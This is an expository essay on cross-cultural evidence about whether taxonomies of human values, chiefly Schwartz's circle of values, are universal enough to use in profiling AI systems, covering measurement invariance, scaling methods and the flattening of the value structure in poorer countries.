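# Are Human Values Universal Enough to Profile AI Systems? The Cross-Cultural Evidence

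## What it would mean for a taxonomy of values to be universal

A taxonomy of human values is a fixed set of categories meant to cover everything people consider important, or all their moral concerns. Psychologists and anthropologists have proposed several over the past forty years, usually claiming that the categories hold in every human culture. Researchers now use the same taxonomies to describe the values of AI systems, often assuming that a taxonomy that fits all humans can also neutrally measure machines trained on human text. But calling a taxonomy "universal" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

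Much of the vocabulary comes from Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across many situations, vary in importance, and guide how a person or a group lives. Security and independence fit this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

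The value structure of a population is the pattern of which values go together and which conflict. Its value priorities are the order of importance its members give to those values. A value profile is the full set of scores that a person, population or AI system receives on a taxonomy's categories. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, make the same distinction between structure and priorities, which they call "hierarchy", and treat the central claim of Schwartz's theory as a claim about structure.

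### The four frameworks

Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten categories: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. He also groups them into four higher-order values, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

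The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues developed Morality-as-Cooperation, the theory that morality is a set of solutions to seven recurring problems of cooperation. The corresponding morals are helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession.

Richard Shweder, a cultural anthropologist, distinguishes three kinds of moral reasoning: an ethics of autonomy (harm, rights, justice), an ethics of community (duty, hierarchy, loyalty) and an ethics of divinity (purity, sanctity, sin). He and his colleagues developed this scheme from interviews in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India.

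Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues built partly on Shweder's work, proposes a small number of basic moral concerns that each culture develops in its own way. Its first questionnaire, the MFQ-1, measures five of them (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). The revised MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so it measures six.

Of the four schemes, only Schwartz's includes goals that have little to do with morality, such as pleasure and wealth. It is also the only one that predicts in detail how every category relates to every other, so debates about universal structure are mostly about his scheme.

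### Four claims in one word

The content claim is that people in every culture recognise the categories, and Schwartz makes it for his ten in *Basic Human Values*. It also implies that no category is missing from the list. In his 1994 article, Schwartz accepted that both parts could be tested: respondents everywhere should tell the ten categories apart, and cross-cultural studies should find no eleventh. He tested one candidate, spirituality, and dropped it because it formed a distinct cluster in only 42% of his samples. In research on moral foundations theory, by contrast, Atari and colleagues did find an additional category, according to a review of cross-cultural findings in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This sixth moral concern, *qeirat* (roughly "honour"), appeared in Iran but not in their Western sample, even when they looked for it there.

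The structure claim is that the categories are related to each other in the same way everywhere. Schwartz (2022) argues that people in all places feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and another between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. He attributes these conflicts to the consequences of acting. In any culture, someone who seeks personal success will often get in the way of helping others, and someone who accepts inherited customs will have less room for novelty. Structure claims can still fail. Psychologists long assumed that the "Big Five" personality traits were universal, but among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, a two-factor structure fits best and neither factor resembles any of the five.

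The comparability claim is that a given score means the same thing everywhere, so a 5 for tradition in Lisbon reflects the same attachment to tradition as a 5 in Helsinki. The priorities claim is that people everywhere rank the values in much the same order. Many researchers never expected the priorities claim to hold. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), a large review of psychological differences between populations, left out personal values on the grounds that everyone already expects them to vary and that much research on them sets out to map the variation.

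The claims depend only partly on one another. Populations can share a structure only if they share the values it relates. Schwartz adds that comparisons of priorities should include only values with similar meanings across cultures. He found that the meanings of a few values, including self-respect, detachment and being healthy, varied too much from sample to sample. But two populations can share a structure and still rank the values in opposite orders. In an invented example, four people in population A and four in population B rate three values from 0 to 10.

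| Person | Tradition | Security | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| A2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| A3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| A4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average of A** | **8** | **5** | **3** |
| B1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| B3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| B4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| **Average of B** | **3** | **5** | **8** |

On average, population A ranks tradition first, security second and stimulation last, while population B ranks them in the reverse order. Yet in both populations tradition and security correlate at +0.8, and stimulation correlates with each of them at −0.9. The correlations are identical because B's ratings are A's ratings with five points taken off tradition and five added to stimulation, and a correlation measures only whether people who are above their own population's average on one value are also above average on another. The correlations can also change while the ranking stays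 the same. If the four people in B exchanged their security ratings among themselves, the average would stay at 5, but the correlation between tradition and security could change from +0.8 to −0.8.

### When scores can be compared

The example takes the ratings as given, but a researcher has to infer how much someone cares about tradition from their answers to several questions, or items. People in different countries may answer the same item differently for reasons unrelated to how much they care about tradition. Measurement invariance is evidence that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group.

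The usual statistical model treats an answer as the sum of a fixed starting point and a part that depends on the value:

expected answer = intercept + loading × level of the value

The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose level of the value is zero, with zero set at a reference point such as one group's average. Researchers test for invariance in steps, each stricter than the last.

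Configural invariance requires items to group the same way in every population, so the items meant to measure tradition should group together everywhere, as should those meant to measure power. The European Social Survey uses a short 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which already has difficulty meeting this requirement. Cieciuch and colleagues report that earlier studies of the survey could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs.

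Metric invariance adds equal loadings. One more unit of the value then moves the answers by the same amount in every country, and a researcher can compare how the value relates to other things, for instance whether attachment to tradition goes with religious attendance as closely in Portugal as in Poland. (Strictly, equal loadings license the comparison of covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients; ordinary correlations also depend on how widely people within each group differ.)

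Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers can compare averages across groups only when it holds. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the personality test item "Is helpful and not selfish with others". *Renqing*, a set of Chinese social norms that includes a duty of generosity, may shape the answers of people who live under it, regardless of how agreeable they are, so their average on the item would partly reflect the norm.

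Cieciuch and colleagues gave people in eight countries a questionnaire that divides Schwartz's circle into 19 narrower values, with between 201 and 547 respondents in each country. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and rated from 1 to 6 how much that person was like them. The intercept of one item for independence of thought, "Being creative is important to him", deviated beyond the permitted margin in two countries, Finland and Poland.

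Suppose, for example, that the loading is 0.8 in both Germany and Poland, but the intercept is 4.6 in Germany and 4.1 in Poland. A German and a Pole who are both at the reference point will answer 4.6 and 4.1. If both are one unit above it, they will answer 5.4 and 4.9. The half-point gap appears at every level, so comparing national averages on this item would make Poles look less attached to independent thought than Germans when they are no different. Correlations within Poland would be unaffected, because everyone's answer is lower by the same half point. The same arithmetic applies in the table, and it explains why researchers can often establish a shared structure in data that can't be used to compare averages.

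Some methodologists accept partial invariance, which allows for a bad item as long as at least two of a value's items have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Independence of thought met this weaker standard in all eight countries, but tradition did not. Although tradition's three items had equal loadings everywhere, and so fully met the metric standard, it failed the exact scalar test in every country. Researchers could therefore ask whether tradition has the same correlates in Italy as in New Zealand, but not which country is more traditional. Overall, 10 of the 19 values showed scalar invariance in the exact test.

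How serious this is depends on how much difference between countries one will tolerate. The exact test requires identical intercepts. Cieciuch and colleagues reran the analysis with a Bayesian method that allows small random differences between countries. All 19 values met this looser test, though stimulation, achievement and humility did so only after the researchers doubled the permitted variance from 0.01 to 0.02. They say that nobody yet knows how much variance is too much, and that it is too early to abandon the exact test. They also used convenience samples, mostly young and between 58% and 77% female depending on the country, so the result may not hold for whole populations.

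The wider evidence gives little reason for confidence in comparisons of average scores across cultures. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on personality measures, including values measures, and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. They credit the 21-item values questionnaire with partial scalar invariance, whereas earlier European Social Survey work found that the seven separable values reached only metric invariance. The two findings are compatible because invariance is a property of a questionnaire in a particular set of groups and has to be tested again in each new set. The problem also affects the claim about priorities. A population's ranking of values comes from its average scores, so if the intercepts for one value are out of line in one country, that value can move up or down the country's ranking without any difference in what people care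 about.

### How many cultures are enough

Even a well-measured pattern is known to be universal only among the societies that have been studied. Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, distinguishes absolute universals, which appear in all human populations (language and music are his examples), from near-universals, which appear in most, such as the ability to make fire, and from statistical universals, which appear above a threshold fixed in advance. Most findings about values can support at best a near-universal or statistical claim. Anthropologists have compiled deliberately diverse lists of societies to test such claims, including the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186, but Singh points out that lists of this size leave out much of human diversity and that the societies on them are not fully independent of one another. Neighbouring societies borrow from each other, so a pattern found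 everywhere is not necessarily innate. Domesticated dogs, for example, are widespread because they spread from place to place, and a moral category could in principle have done the same.

Psychology draws on a narrower range of societies than anthropology. Henrich and colleagues popularised the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the populations that psychologists most often study. They cite an analysis of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. In later counts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, more than 90% of experimental participants still came from the United States, Canada and a few countries of Western Europe. The term is useful as a warning about generalising but makes a poor scientific category. Its inventors asked researchers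 not to divide the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, since the societies outside the label have little in common beyond not being WEIRD. Research on values has sampled more widely than most of psychology. Schwartz's 1994 article drew on 97 samples from 44 countries on every inhabited continent. But 83 of those samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students, and he noted that the test extended only to contemporary literate cultures.

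### What AI researchers borrow

Researchers use these taxonomies to profile the values of AI systems in three ways. They give a language model the human questionnaire and score its answers as they would a person's, label the text it produces with the taxonomy's categories and count the labels, or compare its scores with those of human populations to see which it most resembles. Labelling depends most on the content claim, because a value with no category goes uncounted. Scoring a questionnaire also presupposes that the items correlate with one another in a model's answers as they do in people's. Comparing a model with human averages requires something like scalar invariance between people and machines, as well as invariance among the human populations themselves. Atari and colleagues made an early comparison with human populations in 2023, using a broader set of measures than any one taxonomy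 of values. They compared ChatGPT's answers to global survey questions and psychological tasks with those of representative samples from around the world. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, New Zealand and Germany, and unlike those of people in Africa and the Middle East.

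## How Schwartz's circle of values is derived, and the surveys that support it

Most of the evidence for a shared structure of values comes from questionnaires. Respondents rate how important various goals are to them, and researchers convert the correlations between the ratings into a map on which each value is a point. Schwartz predicts that the points will form a circle in a particular order. Some steps of the conversion affect the map's shape, so the survey results are easier to judge if one knows how the conversion works.

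### The ten values and the refined set of 19

Schwartz traces the ten values to three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Every society must meet these requirements, so he expects every society to recognise the values. The table gives shortened versions of his definitions, along with the narrower values into which he and his colleagues later divided the circle.

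| Higher-order value | Basic value | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
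| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | (none) | Face: keeping one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition: commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
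| Conservation | Conformity: restraint of actions that would upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | (none) | Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to | Dependability; caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

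The rows follow the order of the original circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first, on the circle. Tradition and conformity share a wedge of the circle, with tradition further from the centre.

Researchers also divide the circle in half in two other ways. One separates values with a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) from those with a person focus (openness to change and self-enhancement). The other separates growth values (self-transcendence and openness to change) from self-protection values (self-enhancement and conservation).

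Schwartz thinks of the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, and in 1992 he called his own division of it "arbitrary". In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) looked for a finer division. They identified definitions that combined several goals, then inspected maps from 344 samples in 83 countries to see whether the items for each goal occupied separate regions. Self-direction was split into thought and action. Stimulation was not split, because its items on excitement, novelty and challenge lay close together. The finer categories can separate effects that the broad ones combine. In Italy, Spain and Germany, for example, people who valued societal security were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security made no difference.

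A researcher can therefore work with 4, 10 or 19 categories without contradicting the theory. The theory does predict the order of the values around the circle, and survey data can show that prediction to be wrong.

### The two questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate 56 or 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives, usually from 0 (not important) to 7 (extremely important). Each value comes with a short explanation, as in the stimulation item "an exciting life (stimulating experiences)".

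This format worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents compare themselves with short portraits of people of their own gender. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) gives an example from the final version, the PVQ-RR: "It is important to her to care for nature". The item measures the nature part of universalism without using the word "value".

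The PVQ-RR has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values. Four of the six possible answers express some degree of similarity to the person portrayed, because people tend to endorse values and the designers wanted finer distinctions where most answers fall.

### From ratings to a circle

Some people give high ratings to everything. To correct for this, researchers centre the ratings by subtracting each respondent's average from each of their answers. Suppose Ana rates tradition 5 and averages 5 over all the items, while Ben rates tradition 4 and averages 3. Ana's centred score for tradition is 0 and Ben's is +1. Relative to their other values, tradition matters more to Ben than to Ana, even though his raw rating is lower.

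Centring has a side effect. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so anyone who scores high on some values must score low on others, and some correlations between values have to be negative. If *k* centred scores each have variance *s*² and their average correlation is *r̄*, the variance of their sum is

*k s*² + *k*(*k* − 1) *r̄ s*²

Since the sum is zero for everyone, its variance is also zero. Solving for *r̄* gives

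*r̄* = −1/(*k* − 1)

The average correlation is therefore about −0.06 with 19 values, −0.11 with ten and −0.33 with four. With two values it is always −1. So a modest negative correlation between two of the four higher-order values is weak evidence that people feel a conflict between them. But centring can't produce a circle by itself. If people's raw ratings of ten values were unrelated and equally variable, centring would give every pair the same correlation of −0.11, so no value would have a neighbour or an opposite.

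Researchers then correlate the centred scores across respondents and apply multidimensional scaling, which places more highly correlated values closer together on a plane. One common conversion sets the distance between two values at √(2(1 − *r*)), which gives 0.9 for a correlation of 0.6, 1.4 for a correlation of 0 and 1.8 for a correlation of −0.6. The distances among ten or 19 values rarely fit perfectly on a plane, so the program searches for the arrangement with the least overall distortion, or stress. Researchers can rotate the map freely because it has no natural top or bottom.

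In the last step, the researcher partitions a map of individual items by drawing lines outwards from the centre, and checks whether the items for each value fall within one wedge. Cieciuch, Hulak and colleagues show such a map for 10,439 Poles aged 10 to 94. It divides into ten wedges, and the few stray items all lie in a neighbouring wedge. For example, an achievement item lies in the wedge for power. But placing the lines takes some judgement, and a researcher who expects ten wedges may be inclined to find them.

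### Whether the method creates the circle

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, object that multidimensional scaling is biased towards circles, citing a 1998 demonstration by Hubert, Arabie and Meulman. If ten values were all equally dissimilar, no flat map could show them correctly, and one with little distortion would spread them around a centre. A roughly round shape is therefore poor evidence for the theory.

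The order of the values around the circle is better evidence than the circular shape, because a bias towards round shapes does not favour the order Schwartz predicted over any other. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same.

Researchers can also test the correlations directly, without drawing a map. As Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the relationship between circumplexes*, describe, psychologists used to look for a circular pattern by eye and later adopted a statistical procedure that Browne published in 1992. It gives each value an angle on the circle and makes the correlation between two values, after allowing for measurement error, depend only on the angle θ between them:

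ρ(θ) = β0 + β1 cos θ + β2 cos 2θ + …

The weights β0, β1, β2 and so on are non-negative and add up to 1, so a value correlates perfectly with itself (θ = 0). Suppose β0 is 0.2, β1 is 0.8 and the other weights are zero.

| Angle between two values | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 36° (neighbours, if ten values are evenly spaced) | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 90° | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.20 |
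| 180° (opposites) | 0.2 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.60 |

The weight β0 represents whatever raises all the correlations together, such as some respondents' habit of rating everything highly. In this example, with ten evenly spaced values of equal variance, centring each respondent's ratings would remove β0. The correlations would then equal cos θ, and the correlation between opposite values would fall from −0.60 to −1. Very strong oppositions in centred data are therefore partly caused by the centring.

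A program finds the angles and weights that best reproduce the observed correlations, then measures the remaining misfit. The model is called a quasi-circumplex because correlation falls with distance around the circle, but neighbouring values need not be equally spaced. This suits Schwartz's theory, which predicts only the order of the values. A good fit isn't enough to support the theory, though, because the estimated angles can still put the values in the wrong order.

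The formula has supported the circle less consistently than the maps have. Steinmetz and colleagues sorted 318 correlation matrices, covering 251,239 respondents, into eight clusters and applied the formula to them. Three clusters fitted well on both the fit statistics and the order of the values, and two clearly failed.

### Surveys across countries

Schwartz first tested the ten values in 1992, in 20 countries. Early studies with the SVS relied mainly on schoolteachers and university students. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues tested a refined set of 19 values with an early version of the new questionnaire, using 15 samples from 10 countries (6,059 people). Respondents distinguished all 19, and the order of the values around the circle largely matched the prediction.

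Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report the broadest test of the refined set in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. They collected PVQ-RR data in 32 languages from 53,472 people between 2017 and 2020. A map based on all 49 groups, weighted equally, showed the 19 values in exactly the predicted order. But the spacing was uneven, and societal security lay closer to the centre than expected because it correlated more with universalism than the theory predicts.

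Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's map to match the overall one as closely as possible. They measured the similarity with Tucker's phi, a coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of coordinates are proportional, and counted anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on Social versus Person Focus, with an average phi of 0.96. On Growth versus Self-Protection, 40 groups matched (the article's summary table marks 41), with an average of 0.93 and closer matches in more developed countries.

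These figures are impressive, but the test is fairly lenient. Phi is calculated after rotation towards the target, which itself raises the agreement. Phi also summarises a whole axis in one number, so a group can pass 0.90 even if some neighbouring values are out of order.

The questionnaire also makes a large difference. When Schwartz and Cieciuch reduced their data to the original ten values, the average phi across both axes was 0.95. They contrast this with Fischer's 2013 analysis of 53 samples of teachers who took the SVS, where the average was 0.53. They conclude that the PVQ-RR is the better instrument, and they may well be right. But the gap also means that how clearly the circle appears depends partly on how researchers ask about values.

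The samples were diverse but far from representative. Individual researchers recruited them for their own projects, and most were convenience samples. Schwartz and Cieciuch don't say how many consisted of students, but the average age was under 25 in 19 of the 49 groups, which suggests that students were common. They also don't classify the countries by income. By a rough count, six groups came from poorer countries (Ghana, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Ukraine and Vietnam) and none from the very poorest. Ghana and South Africa were the only countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and respondents in both answered in English.

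### The circle in China

A large sample from one country can show details that are lost in a 49-group average. For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found both oppositions between the higher-order values.

Some individual values were not where the theory places them. The theory puts dependability (being a trustworthy member of one's group) in benevolence, but in the Chinese data it lay between self-enhancement and conservation, opposite caring, the other half of benevolence. Both kinds of security lay near universalism. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see a reputation for integrity as necessary for success and regard their own safety as linked to everyone's.

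These explanations are plausible, but the authors offered them after seeing the results. The three dependability items also had low internal consistency (0.55, where 1 is perfect), so imprecise measurement could have contributed to dependability's displacement. However, Wang and colleagues say that the Chinese sample in the 49-group study placed dependability in a similar position, which makes a chance result less likely. The shift in societal security may not be specifically Chinese, since that value also leaned towards universalism in the 49-group average.

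Of the respondents whose age and gender were known, more than half were under 18, and the school pupils filled in the questionnaire during class. Wang and colleagues compared each age group's map with the map of the whole Chinese sample. Most were similar, but the map for people aged 51 to 60 was not (phi was 0.78 on one axis and 0.48 on the other). That group had only 91 people, too few to show whether older Chinese people organise their values differently. Even a high phi in this comparison shows only that an age group resembles other Chinese respondents.

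Other Chinese evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that five of six Chinese samples fitted the ten-value circle rather poorly, but that Heim and colleagues later found the circle in a larger sample of 10,652 students at four universities.

### Whether the circle exists within one person

All these surveys correlate values across people, but Schwartz's explanation is about conflicts individuals face when making decisions. If the circle also holds within a person, that person's ratings should fall with distance around the circle from their most important value and be lowest on the opposite side. Someone who cares most about achievement should rate power and hedonism nearly as high, and benevolence and universalism much lower. Someone who rated achievement and benevolence highest and everything between them lowest would not fit this pattern.

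Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, tested this with a method called unfolding. It places people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. They analysed five samples, including a representative sample of Britons, a general population sample of Americans, and university students in Britain and Iran. The participants had answered different versions of the SVS and PVQ. Clear circles appeared in all five samples, and the model represented most individuals well. Gollan and Witte had already found in 2014 that individual profiles can fit the circle.

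Unfolding also helps with the objection about bias, because researchers who use it don't assume that the values form a circle, as Borg and Bardi point out in a separate paper. But the evidence concerns how one person's priorities fit together at a given time, so it doesn't show that people who become more ambitious also become less kind.

### Sorting values by meaning

The circle also appears when people judge what values mean instead of how much they care about them. In seven studies, psychologists asked 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil to rate how similar values were, sort them into piles or arrange them in space. The results broadly matched Schwartz's circle, both across participants and within individuals. Habits such as rating everything as important can't explain this, because participants weren't asked to rate importance.

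The finding suggests another explanation for part of the circle. People may rate wealth and social power similarly because the two ideas are close in meaning, even if they have never had to choose between either of them and helping someone. To the extent that this is true, the structure is already in language, and an AI system could learn it from text without facing the conflicts that Schwartz believes produce it.

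## Surveys in which the circle flattens: poorer countries and general populations

In many poorer countries, the circle of values looks more like an ellipse. Growth values (self-transcendence and openness to change) lie closer to self-protection values (self-enhancement and conservation) than they do in rich countries. In the most extreme samples, the ellipse is almost a line, with social goals at one end and personal goals at the other. Schwartz himself co-wrote several of the studies that established this pattern, so researchers mostly disagree about how large it is, what causes it and whether a flattened circle still counts as the same structure.

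### How a circle becomes an ellipse

Each of the four higher-order values has two neighbours and one opposite on the circle. Self-transcendence and conservation are neighbours with a social focus, while openness to change and self-enhancement are neighbours with a personal focus. The other two neighbouring pairs are self-transcendence and openness to change (the growth pair) and conservation and self-enhancement (the self-protection pair). If the four values were evenly spaced on a round circle, all four neighbouring pairs would correlate equally. The circle flattens when the social and personal pairs correlate more highly than the growth and self-protection pairs.

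The numbers in this table are illustrative and describe two imaginary countries.

| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between neighbours with the same focus (*a*) | +0.3 | 0 |
| Correlation within the growth pair and within the self-protection pair (*b*) | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Correlation between opposites (*c*) | −0.6 | −0.65 |
| **Variance on Social versus Person Focus** | **60%** | **49%** |
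| **Variance on Growth versus Self-Protection** | **20%** | **34%** |

If each value has a variance of 1, the four together have a variance of 4. The variance along each axis is

Social versus Person Focus: 1 + *a* − *b* − *c*

Growth versus Self-Protection: 1 − *a* + *b* − *c*

In the poorer country, the first formula gives 1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.4, which is 60% of 4, and the second gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, or 20%. In the richer country, they give 1.95 and 1.35. Lengths on the map are proportional to the square root of the variance, so the ellipse's short axis is 58% as long as its long axis in the poorer country and 83% as long in the richer country.

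The correlation between opposites enters both formulas in the same way, so a sharper conflict between opposites lengthens both axes and leaves the difference between them, 2(*a* − *b*), unchanged. Two countries can therefore have equally strong conflicts between opposite values even though one country's structure is nearly round and the other's is close to a line.

### The first signs in the maps

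*Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues, 2008) compared Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) responses from one sample of students and one sample of teachers in each of 38 countries. The average map across all the samples fitted the theory very well, but the maps of individual samples departed from it. Random variation in who took part explained some of these departures. The rest followed a pattern, with a greater contrast between growth and self-protection values in more developed countries. Within samples, the correlation between the two groups of values ranged from about −0.7 to −0.2.

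Teachers and students do not represent a country's whole population. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The structural organization of human values*, analyzed 71 nationally representative samples from 32 countries in the European Social Survey, which uses a 21-item portrait questionnaire. The circle appeared again, and more developed countries again tended to show fewer departures from the predicted map (r = −0.65).

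The method probably favoured the circle. In a working paper on the same three rounds of the survey, Bilsky and Janik (2008) describe starting the scaling program with every item already in its theoretical position. The program then searches for a better arrangement, and may settle on one close to where it began. Bilsky and Janik defend this by arguing that, among maps with similar distortion, the one nearest the hypothesis is the most interesting. The procedure is a good test of whether the data are compatible with a circle, but a weaker test of whether they require one. If the published analysis began in the same way, its finding of more departures from the circle in less developed countries is more convincing.

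### How much of the second axis is left

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz concluded that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall (2012) thought "somewhat" understated correlations of this size, and measured the second axis directly. They divided the variance in answers from 98 European Social Survey samples, drawn from 33 countries, into parts, including one for the habit of giving similar answers to every item and one for each of the two axes.

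| Source of variance | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers to every item | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) |
| Social versus Person Focus | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) |
| Growth versus Self-Protection | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) |

Each of the 21 items contributes 4.8% of the total variance, so an axis with a smaller share carries less information than a single question. The share for Growth versus Self-Protection fell below 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, including every sample from Turkey and Ukraine. Placing an AI system on this axis would mean profiling it by a difference that hardly exists among Turkish respondents.

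Strack and Dobewall also built an index of development from GDP per capita, secure employment, women's share of parliamentary seats, broadband subscriptions and research jobs. Within each round of the survey, the index correlated at 0.76 with the share of variance on Growth versus Self-Protection. They concluded that the conflict between social and personal values is universal, but the contrast between growth and self-protection is not. Their data came only from Europe and its immediate neighbours, so they cannot establish that the conflict between social and personal values is universal.

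### Which pairs of values change

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, extended the question to 104 countries. They calculated the six correlations between the higher-order values in each of 376 samples instead of drawing maps. The samples came from six rounds of the European Social Survey, two waves of the World Values Survey, and the teachers and students who had taken the SVS.

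| Pair | Relation | Range across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | Opposites | −0.86 to −0.45 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposites | −0.76 to −0.26 |
| Growth pair and self-protection pair | Neighbours | −0.72 to 0.08 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Neighbours with a person focus | −0.36 to 0.60 |
| Self-transcendence and conservation | Neighbours with a social focus | −0.45 to 0.55 |

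Opposing values correlated negatively in every sample. But Rudnev and colleagues had centred the scores, which tends to make correlations negative, so a correlation as weak as −0.26 is not evidence that the values conflict.

The correlations between neighbours varied much more, and they varied with income. In richer countries, all four tended to be closer to zero, as in the illustrative table. Neighbours with the same focus were less positively correlated, and the growth and self-protection pairs were less negatively correlated. National income per person explained up to 40% of the differences between samples. It had no clear effect on the correlations between opposites once Rudnev and colleagues allowed for schooling or income inequality.

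Centring produces part of the negative correlation within the growth pair, so the correlation is not evidence that people who enjoy novelty care little about others. If opposites correlate at −0.6 and the structure is perfectly round, centring leaves every pair of neighbours at about −0.2, so only correlations below that suggest flattening. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations became positive, even those between opposites. But the order of the pairs, from most to least compatible, stayed similar, and the effect of income on neighbouring values remained.

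Rudnev and colleagues, including Schwartz, conclude that the structure tends towards one dimension in less developed countries and two in more developed ones. The flatter structure in poorer countries can distort other research. Davidov and colleagues reported in 2008 that self-transcendence was more strongly associated with favourable attitudes to immigrants in richer countries than in poorer ones. Rudnev and colleagues point out that in poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence usually score low on openness to change. If openness also makes people more welcoming, the two effects partly cancel out, and an analysis that omits openness will underestimate the effect of self-transcendence.

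### The kind of person who is rare in poorer countries

Sorting people instead of values makes the correlations easier to picture. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) used latent class analysis to group respondents from 33 European countries who had similar profiles. They found six classes at first and five in the version published in 2016.

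Rudnev and colleagues report that four of those five classes, with about 80% of respondents, differ mainly in whether they put social or personal goals first. People in the fifth class strongly value both openness to change and self-transcendence. This class makes up a larger share of the population in richer countries, and some of the poorer countries had no respondents in it.

When few people combine independence with concern for everyone's welfare, most of those who value independence highly will also value success and power. That would be enough to flatten the circle towards a contrast between Social and Person Focus. The same regional difference appears when researchers test how well each person's values fit the circle. Gollan and Witte found that the profiles of more than 70% of European respondents fitted it well, but that the fit was poorer in southern and eastern Europe.

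### Students and general populations

Much of the early support for the circle came from students and teachers, so the flattening might reflect who was surveyed rather than a difference between countries. Fontaine and colleagues found that students fitted the average structure better than teachers did.

The meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues allows a better test. They formed their eight clusters of matrices before looking at where the matrices in each came from. The RMSEA in the table measures misfit to the circular formula, and they accepted values below 0.06.

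| Main contents of cluster | Matrices | Share from non-students | RMSEA | Order of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic Europe, many students | 36 | 39% | Not available | Good |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 43 | 100% | 0.080 | Very bad |
| Mixed, including seven of the eight African matrices | 36 | 53% | 0.092 | Very bad |
| Latin Europe, Latin America and German-speaking countries, mostly students | 47 | 30% | 0.046 | Very good |
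| Europe, other surveys | 35 | 63% | 0.094 | Good |
| German-speaking and Nordic countries, mostly European Social Survey | 50 | 96% | 0.057 | Good |
| Latin Europe and English-speaking countries | 54 | 50% | 0.000 | Good |
| English-speaking countries and Latin America, mostly SVS | 17 | 35% | 0.038 | Bad |

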